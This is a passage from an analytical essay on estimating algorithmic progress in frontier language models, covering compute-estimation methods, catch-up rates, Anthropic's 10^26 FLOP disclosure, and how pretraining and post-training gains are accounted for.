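A commenter objected that such models accounted for the whole result. He thought that Meta and xAI had used enormous amounts of compute in Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 to make up for inefficient methods, and that without these models the estimate would be close to earlier ones. He suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

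Scher replied by removing models one at a time and recalculating each line. Llama 3.1-405B appeared on only one line and wasn't the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the reduction at the threshold of 45 was still more than 3,000× a year. The thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, which involved neither model, gave reductions of between 16× and 26× a year. When he removed both models from the whole analysis, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

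The commenter accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the method unreliable because the results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter. That seems right. Removing two inefficient models doesn't help if other lines also start too high. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 had no usable compute estimates or scores. It scored 21.5, so OpenAI had used far more compute than a score of 5 required. When a small later model barely reaches 5, that excess is counted as algorithmic progress. Scher also agreed that missing closed models could distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but it was left out because there was no good enough estimate of its compute.

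A comparison between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, though it took about 11 times less compute to train. If that pace held for a year, the reduction would be 46×. Some of the newer model's advantage comes from inference compute, because it writes out long reasoning before it answers and generated about seven times as much text on the index. But Scher found that the pretrained versions of the two models were also very close in capability. This is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient, but the result makes a catch-up rate of tens of times per year believable.

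Scher and the commenter disagreed much more about the method than about the rate. Scher's best guess was lower than his title suggests: catch-up of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. The commenter forecast how much compute it would take, a year later, to match a September 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which implied a reduction of about 13×.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

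Short intervals cause even larger errors when the data include Grok 4. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement repeated every month, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in the summer of 2025 would then take 4 × 10^17 FLOP a year later, about 200,000 times less than Meta used to train the smallest Llama 2 model.

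Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning, and the problem does occur in Scher's data. When he included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became a data point on the trend lines for scores of 50 and above. Each of those lines then covered less than three months, and the estimated yearly reductions in compute ranged from 145 million-fold to 3 × 10^16-fold, so Scher gave those thresholds no weight.

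The calculation goes wrong because it treats a difference between two developers as a change over one month. Different release dates would change the result even if the methods behind both models stayed the same. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 six months after Grok 4, the yearly rate would be 5^2, or 25×, and after a full year's delay it would be 5×. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 before Grok 4, Grok 4 wouldn't have appeared on the catch-up line at all, because it reached the same level with more compute.

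Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI focused on new post-training techniques, which had become available around September 2024, and applied them to a smaller model. Competition left too little time to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. So OpenAI chose the amount of compute partly in response to the quality of its methods, which is a problem for any analysis that treats compute and methods as independent.

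Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that a regression underestimates algorithmic progress if developers with better methods also train on more data, and overestimates it if better methods let them succeed with less data. In simulations where methods improved by 45% a year, the average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers' methods differ.

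Restricting the sample to the most capable models makes the overestimate more likely. Among models with the same score, those with more compute must have a lower b, because C = k × ln(F) + b. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Grok 4 scored 2.51. Grok 4 used five times as much compute, which adds 0.27 to the gap, so their values of b differ by 0.41, more than the central estimate for a whole year. With so few models at the frontier, the estimated trend can depend on which company released a model last.

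### Using the same models for capability and compute

Another error is to measure the index's yearly rise on the best models but compute growth on the largest training runs, because the best models often don't come from the largest runs. Epoch AI notes that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 5× a year, but that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies.

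Threefold growth over two and a half years is only about 1.55× a year. Dividing the 26-fold yearly growth in effective compute by 1.55 instead of 5 raises the residual from 5.3× to 17×. Using the largest runs instead of the best models would therefore make the yearly improvement in methods look less than a third as large.

This mismatch can also be reversed, so no fixed correction works for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses compute growth of 4.1× a year for notable models, a broad group that includes highly cited and widely used ones, and distinguishes this from the faster growth among top-performing models. An analyst who combined the broad group's compute growth with the top performers' index trend would overestimate the improvement in methods.

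The remedy is to choose the list of models first and fit both trends to it. If both trends are ordinary least-squares lines through the same models and dates, dividing total effective-compute growth by physical compute growth gives exactly the same residual as working out b for each model. If a record-setting model has no compute estimate, the analyst should either remove it from both trends or keep it in both with a range of possible compute values. Removing such models limits the result to those whose compute outsiders can estimate, which may not be typical of the frontier.

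## Estimating compute growth when developers do not disclose it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold most of the records on capability tests, but none of them routinely publishes the training compute of its models. Analysts can calculate a Llama model's training compute from the parameter and token counts that Meta discloses, but for GPT-5 or Claude they have to infer it from chips, spending, prices or test results.

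The residual depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much a developer used in any one year. Compute estimates that are all wrong by the same factor therefore don't affect it, but errors that grow over time bias it.

### Chips, parameters and tokens

If an analyst knows which chips a developer used and for how long, the calculation is short:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

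Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. One of its worked examples is the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI, which took about 2,500 V100-days (one V100 chip running for one day is one V100-day). The chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30%:

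2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilization the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so this assumption changes the result by less than a factor of two. The number format can matter more, because chips run faster when they calculate with fewer bits. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported using one V100 for a week but did not report the precision of the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, not knowing the precision could by itself change the estimate by a factor of 4.

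For most closed models, the number of chips and the training time are guesses too. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about both. Epoch AI rates each estimate in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is rated speculative, so the interval around the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. Hardly anyone would believe that GPT-4 took less compute than Llama 2-70B, as the low end implies, so the rating is better read as a warning that the estimate is uncertain than as a measured interval.

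The alternative is to count the operations, which Epoch AI prefers when possible because it requires no assumption about hardware utilization. For the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 per token for a prediction. Training takes three times as many operations per token, so the 7.5 billion training tokens required about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. For large language models, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives nearly the same result as a layer-by-layer count, with less work.

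For closed models, analysts usually have a guess at the number of active parameters but no token count. They often assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gets the most capability from a given amount of compute. Doubling the guessed parameter count then also doubles the assumed token count, which quadruples the estimated compute. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a model with 300 billion active parameters takes 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one with 600 billion takes 1.3 × 10^26.

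The ratio of training tokens to parameters has also changed over time. When many people will use a model, its developer can save money by training a smaller one on more text, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* cites Meta's step from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3-70B, in which training compute grew but model size did not. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so compute rose about 7.5-fold. An analyst who knew only the two sizes and assumed a fixed ratio would have concluded that compute had not grown.

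### Spending and serving costs

Training compute can be estimated from spending instead of chip counts. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that amounts to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision.

This works reasonably well if someone has reported the cost of a single training run. More often, only a company's total spending is available, which also pays for serving users and for research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. At $2 an hour, that entire sum would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending, so the total does very little to narrow down the size of any single run.

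Spending might still indicate how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in purchased compute of about 6× a year for Anthropic and 4.5× for OpenAI. These rates cover everything the companies do with their chips. They apply to individual training runs only if those runs take a constant share of the spending, and Anthropic's case suggests that the share can shrink considerably.

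Analysts can also use the prices developers charge to estimate a model's size. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, so the cost of serving a token depends on the number of active parameters. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million tokens and the analyst assumes that three-quarters of this is gross margin. The remaining $1.25 has to cover the chips. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, it must process 1.6 million tokens an hour, which is possible at 40% utilization for a model with about 450 billion active parameters. At 65% utilization, the same price would fit a model with about 720 billion.

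At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that difference in size means 2.6 times as much training compute. The margin has a larger effect. If the margin were half the price instead of three-quarters, the model could be twice as large and its training compute four times as high. A company may also price a model low to win customers, or high because it has no competitor.

Those sums leave out the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text a model has already read. The model has to reread this cache for every new token, which can be a large part of the cost in a long conversation. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, infers the size of the cache in closed models from open ones. For models with the same number of active parameters, his upper bound, from Llama 3-405B, is 20 times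 his lower bound, from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model's output speed also limits its size, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory for each new token. This limit can be very loose. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists one Nvidia GB200 rack as having 13.4 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. At 35 tokens per second to each user, the rack could read 16.5 terabytes between tokens, which is more than its whole memory, so that speed doesn't rule out any model that fits in the rack. Developers can also speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check at once. Epoch AI bases its calculations on the open model Kimi K2.6 and acknowledges that it knows little about the architecture of closed frontier models.

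### Why benchmark scores cannot supply the missing figure

When analysts have no information about a model's hardware, size or data, they can still estimate its compute from its performance. Epoch AI collects models with known compute and known scores, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and leaving some out provides a check. If Epoch AI knows something about the developer's chips, it combines that with the estimate.

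The result is a reasonable guess at a closed model's compute if its methods are about as efficient as those of the reference models. It cannot be used to measure progress in methods, because it already assumes how efficient the closed model's methods are.

In the earlier example, two models were 0.5 index units apart. The newer one used four times as much compute, and better methods accounted for 0.27 units of the gap, equivalent to a 4.9-fold increase in compute. If the older model is the reference and the newer one is closed, an analyst reads the newer model's compute off the reference curve. This attributes the entire 0.5 units to compute and gives an estimate of about 20 times the reference model's compute. The analyst then subtracts the effect of that compute from the gain and finds that methods did not improve. The analyst would find no improvement for any score and any true improvement,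 because, in the notation used earlier, the imputed value of F is the one that makes b equal to the reference models' b.

For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to reference models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This should make the compute estimates more accurate, but it does not remove the problem, because the b used for closed models still comes from the reference group.

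Epoch AI says such estimates should be excluded from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. When it compared compute growth in China with growth elsewhere, using data from January 2025, it applied the procedure to 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept these estimates out of its main dataset at the time because they were more speculative than most. Adding them did not noticeably change the growth rates.

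Using compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study compute growth alone was legitimate. The reasoning becomes circular again when someone divides the total from a capability index by a growth rate from a sample that includes these estimates, because part of the measured compute growth comes from benchmark scores. The effect was evidently small in this case, but it might not be in a sample made up mostly of closed models.

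An analyst who has to guess a model's size will tend to guess higher if the model is very good, even when the formal method uses only chips or prices. This milder version of the problem is harder to filter out because database labels do not record whether a model's performance influenced the estimate.

### The figure of 5× a year

The standard estimate of yearly growth in frontier compute comes from Epoch AI. In its November 5, 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. This is consistent with its estimate that training costs have risen 3.5× a year, because multiplying 3.5 by the yearly 1.49× gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2.

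Epoch AI's trend follows the top five models, but its *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one of the ten with the most training compute at release. Both samples follow the largest training runs, which may not be the ones that produced the capability records.

The choice of models modestly affects the estimate of compute growth. In Epoch AI's China comparison, compute outside China grew 4.8× a year among the ten largest models and 4.2× among successive record-holders. Allowing the trend to change pace at the end of 2019 gave 4.3×. Dividing the 26× yearly growth in effective compute by 4.2 or 4.8 leaves 6.3× or 5.5×, respectively, for algorithmic progress.

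Epoch AI calculated confidence intervals for that comparison by repeating the whole analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the models. These intervals show how much the result depends on which models are in the sample. They do not account for errors that many of the estimates share, such as a mistaken belief about the number format that developers use. If the interval of 4× to 6× was calculated the same way, the real uncertainty is larger.

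It is also unclear how well the trend describes the most recent models. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5× a year, the largest run of November 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer may have trained a model that large without disclosing it. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5× a year since 2024, so runs that grow 5× a year need twice as large a share of the new chips every year. Developers can sustain this for a while by concentrating more chips on one run or training for longer, but not indefinitely.

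### How compute errors reach the residual

If the interval of 4× to 6× for compute growth is correct, it has little effect on the result. With a total of 26×, growth of 4×, 5× or 6× leaves a residual of 6.6×, 5.3× or 4.4×. The choice of compute slope changed the result much more.

Overestimating compute by a constant factor does not affect the measured growth rate. If every figure is twice the true value, the ratio of the last to the first is still correct. But if the overestimate grows over time, measured growth is too high. Suppose the estimates are right at first and three times too high three years later. Measured growth of 5× a year is 125× over the period, but true growth was only about 42×, or 3.5× a year. The residual is then 7.6× a year, not 5.3×.

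The length of the period matters as much as the size of the error. A threefold error that builds up over six years changes the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.2, but one that builds up over a single year changes it by the full factor of 3. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about compute growth in the past year alone.

Estimates of compute growth are likely to drift because developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, but neither for GPT-4 in 2023. Early compute estimates are therefore fairly reliable, while recent ones are largely guesses. People often base these guesses on the existing trend, which can make them too high if growth has slowed.

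OpenAI's recent models show how large the error could be. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov suggests that OpenAI probably built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretraining run as GPT-4o, which he estimates used nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5.1 came out a year and a half after GPT-4o, so someone who assumed a new run on the 5×-per-year trend would have given it 11 times as much compute. If Nesov is right, the two models' training compute differed significantly only in what OpenAI used for further training after that run. His suggestion is a guess, but a release date is weak evidence of when a developer did most of the training.

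Estimates can also understate compute growth if they cover only pretraining while developers put a growing share of compute into later stages. This makes the residual too high.

Independent errors in the compute estimates for individual models distort the measured growth rate less, provided that there are enough models. With 15 models spread evenly over three years and true growth of 5× a year, errors typical of Epoch AI's "confident" rating would put the measured rate between 3.6× and 6.9× nine times out of ten. With "speculative" errors, the range is 1.8× to 14×, and the residual could be from 1.9× to 15×. A trend based only on speculative estimates therefore can't show whether methods or compute contributed more.

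### When the same estimates also determine the slope

Errors about closed models can't affect a compute slope taken from the Llama families. They enter the calculation only through compute growth.

A regression on all models uses the same compute estimates to fit the slope and to measure compute growth, so errors enter twice. In the example with drift, the estimated growth of 5× a year is 1.29 times the true growth of 3.5× on a logarithmic scale. If the data used to fit the slope are stretched in the same way, k comes out at 0.130 instead of 0.168. The total then rises from 26× to 69×, and dividing by 5 leaves a residual of almost 14×, compared with the true 7.6×. Overestimating compute growth therefore makes the residual too low if k comes from the Llama families, but too high if k comes from the same faulty data.

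The error does not change compute's share of the logarithmic growth, however. That share is k × ln(G) / ΔC, and the slope k is too low by the same factor by which ln(G) is too high, so the share is 38% with or without the error. Real errors won't cancel so exactly, but this is another reason to trust the share more than the residual.

Random errors also flatten the slope, but they don't consistently raise or lower the measured growth. Suppose that, after accounting for release date, one standard deviation in the models' true compute is a factor of about 4.5. Errors typical of "confident" estimates would then make the fitted slope about 16% too low, raising the residual from 5.3× to 10×. Errors typical of "speculative" estimates would make the slope about two-thirds too low and raise the residual into the thousands. Models with speculative estimates don't belong in such a regression unless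 the analyst corrects for the errors.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic published an upper limit on the training compute of many of its models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. These included some that had advanced the frontier. He added that people usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The limit covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread that cites a clarification by McCandlish.

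Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same disclosure in his essay on how to measure capabilities when developers want to slow frontier progress. 机器之心 reports that he argued algorithmic progress had been so fast that it dominated the growth in capabilities and made total training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

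The number matters legally because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the information has competitive disadvantages. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

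An upper limit for "most" models gives no figure for any particular model and doesn't identify the exceptions, but it is precise enough to contradict a specific public estimate.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Opus was then the largest class of Claude models. After the disclosure he worked out what he would have to change to bring the estimate down by about a factor of 4:

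| Assumption | Earlier | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing capacity, in H100 chips | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | perhaps 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60% to 70% | perhaps 40% |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

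The last figure in the revised column, 7.3 × 10^25, is six times the assumed 450 billion parameters times the assumed 27 trillion tokens. Counting chips gives almost the same result, because half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second in the 16-bit format, would do a quarter of the work in the same time.

Both columns are consistent with Anthropic's prices. Nesov reconciled the prices with a smaller model by assuming that the chips serving it run less efficiently. Distinguishing between 3 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP therefore required a statement from the developer. Nesov's error was well within what Epoch AI would call "likely", so the estimate was reasonable for an outsider.

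If estimates for the whole frontier had become four times too high over three years, true growth would have been 3.2× a year instead of 5×, and the residual would be 8.4×. But the correction applies to only one family of models, not the whole frontier. Nesov also points out that McCandlish's wording allows for Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable class, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below that threshold are likely to be Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

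### What 10^26 FLOP would imply for the frontier

GPT-4, the best model in early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the usual estimate. If the best models in 2026 took 10^26 FLOP, training compute would have grown fivefold in three years, or 1.7× a year. Dividing 26 by 1.7 leaves a residual of about 15×, almost three times the residual if compute grew 5× a year. Compute's share of the logarithmic growth falls from about half to 16%, which would fit Kaplan's description of algorithmic progress as dominant.

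The result depends on the figure for 2026, as the following calculations show. They all start from GPT-4 and use the same total of 26×:

| Training compute of the best models in 2026 | Growth per year | Residual per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4× | 19× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.7× | 15× |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5× | 11× |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5× | 5.3× |

The first row is relevant because many of the Claude models were well below the limit. The third row uses the compute that Nesov supposes for Claude Fable 5 in one of his calculations. The last row shows the compute the frontier would have reached if it had grown 5× a year from GPT-4, which is 25 times the limit that McCandlish gave.

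A growth rate of around 1.7× is far below Epoch AI's 5×, but close to the rate for most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, which was at most 1.55×. The largest runs used much more compute. Grok 4, for example, took at least five times as much as most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Still, the residual of 15× is not a good estimate for the frontier. The calculation starts with an OpenAI model and ends with Anthropic models, so it counts any difference between the two companies as a change over time. Anthropic has not published the training compute of its best model from early 2023, but if it was only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the company's training compute grew 2.7× a year and the residual is a little under 10×.

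McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, other developers needed more compute to reach similar scores, and estimates based on Claude models would understate the compute used across the frontier. He also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use. A frontier trend also has to include the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the top score on Epoch AI's index in September 2026.

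There is a smaller mismatch in the dates, because the 26× total comes from an index trend that ended in 2025, while the compute figures run to 2026. Every row of the table also starts from GPT-4's compute, which is one of Epoch AI's speculative estimates. If GPT-4 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, growth to 10^26 was under 1.4× a year and the residual is 19×.

Compute figures for Anthropic's best model in each year since 2023 would be more useful than a limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models. An analyst could then compare Anthropic's compute growth with the rise in its models' scores, and any constant efficiency advantage over other developers would cancel out.

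## Whether gains from post-training count as algorithmic

McCandlish's limit of 10^26 FLOP covers all the compute Anthropic used to train a model, but many outside estimates cover less. The rule of six operations per parameter per token describes pretraining, so analysts who rely on it leave out post-training, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely.

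That omission mattered little while post-training used a tiny share of the compute. But since late 2024, developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. This training raised index scores a great deal, sometimes with hardly any change to the pretrained model. Whether such a gain counts as algorithmic depends on which compute the analyst subtracts.

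### Three ways to do the accounts

A pretraining-only account subtracts only the growth in pretraining compute. Every gain from post-training then falls into the residual, including gains that came from more reinforcement learning. This is the right account for someone who wants to know how much capability developers can get out of a pretraining run of a given size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, measures the value of reasoning training in terms of pretraining compute. Many other analysts use the same account only because parameters and tokens are all they can estimate.

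A full-training account subtracts all the compute used to train the model. Post-training then adds to the residual only if it raised the score more than the same amount of extra compute would have with the old methods. Developers planning a budget need this version. Regulators do too, since California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. Ho's best guess of about 10× a year also refers to all training compute.

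A three-part account reports post-training separately:

rise in index = gain from pretraining compute + gain from pretraining methods + gain from post-training

Measuring gains from pretraining and post-training separately is most useful to forecasters, because the stages face different limits. Pretraining needs large amounts of text, while reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program or another model can grade. Kaplan comes closest to doing this by reporting each model's pretraining loss alongside its score after post-training.

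The usual definition of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI also uses, refers to training compute but doesn't specify how much of the training to count. A commenter on MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress thought the estimated rate was too high, partly because later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. Aaron Scher replied that later models were also more likely to use the transformer architecture, which everyone calls algorithmic progress. He allowed that reasoning training might be different, because a reasoning model may save training compute by using more compute when it answers.

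His comparison holds for the discovery that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason, but less well for later spending on the same technique. A developer who runs ten times as much reinforcement learning with an unchanged method is using more compute, yet if we count only pretraining compute, the resulting gains are classed as algorithmic progress.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

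Developers can measure pretraining loss before post-training begins, so outsiders can use published losses to isolate pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over all the tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%.

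OpenAI's chief scientist published such losses on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan responded twelve days later with Anthropic's losses and with AECI scores for both companies' models, which 机器之心 reports in detail. The table adds scores from Ho and colleagues' index and converts them into compute at the average slope of 0.168:

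| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Ho and colleagues' index | Effective compute relative to the developer's first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 | 1× |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 | 7× |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 | 21× |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 | 82× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 | 1× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, also called 3.6) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 | 2.6× |
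| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 | 11× |

Comparisons between models from the same company are safer than comparisons across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so their losses can't be compared. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in public ones.

The index rose by 0.74 units from GPT-4o to o3. Dividing by the compute slope of 0.168 gives 4.4, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(4.4), or about 82. Counting only pretraining compute attributes the whole factor of 82 to algorithms if both models used the same amount. Counting all training compute reduces the algorithmic factor to 41 if post-training doubled o3's total. Both figures depend on the compute slope, which is uncertain and was estimated from Llama models that score well below o3. A slope of 0.22 would lower the factor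 of 82 to 29, and a slope of 0.12 would raise it to nearly 480.

The three-part account also requires an estimate of how much of the gain came from pretraining, and comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough one. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its AECI score 10 points higher. At that ratio, o3's 0.002 advantage in loss would account for 0.7 points of its 22-point gain. This is probably an overestimate, since some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

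GPT-4.5 also suggests that post-training can add more than minor improvements. It had a better pretrained model than o3 but scored 12 AECI points lower. Kaplan points out that a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

A weaker form of Pachocki's view still holds. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If so, reinforcement learning should add more to a better pretrained model, so the gains from the two stages are not independent. Simple addition would put a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning at 159 AECI points (127 + 10 + 22). If the real score were higher, the extra points would come from combining the two stages, and an analyst could credit them to either one.

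### What the loss curves leave out

Two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of pretraining compute, because better methods let a developer get there with a smaller run. Loss therefore reflects both pretraining compute and pretraining methods, and separating them takes the same subtraction as before. Raschka wants OpenAI to publish the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would supply the compute figure needed for that subtraction.

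There are also doubts about the OpenAI data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide an improvement. It should not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with the later models o1 and o3. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

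If the curve is right, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between the two and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This pattern may not be typical of the industry. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together in early 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed level for the three Sonnets. An analyst who took GPT-4o and o3 as representative of the whole frontier would overestimate how much post-training contributed.

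The 2026 figures show that the relation between loss and capability is unsteady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If a given drop in loss brought as many AECI points as it did for GPT-4.5, the later pace would add 56 points a year from pretraining alone. No index shows a gain near that size. METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

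METR's researchers offer a tentative explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If the balance between this skill and pretraining changed at OpenAI, rapid improvement in loss could follow rapid improvement in reasoning without any break in the index.

The relationship between loss and AECI score also varies among Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points above Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.011 lower. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Published losses are therefore most informative when they are the same across models, as with the three Sonnets, because the analyst doesn't have to convert a difference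 in loss into AECI points.

Developers could also blur the boundary between the stages. Kaplan warns that they would be tempted to move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage if pretraining loss were limited. Changing how fast the model learns at the end of pretraining can also worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. In a three-part account, such changes would shift credit from pretraining to post-training even if the finished models were identical.

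### How much compute reinforcement learning uses

Developers can calculate the compute for reinforcement learning much as they do for pretraining, except that the model first has to write the text it learns from:

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

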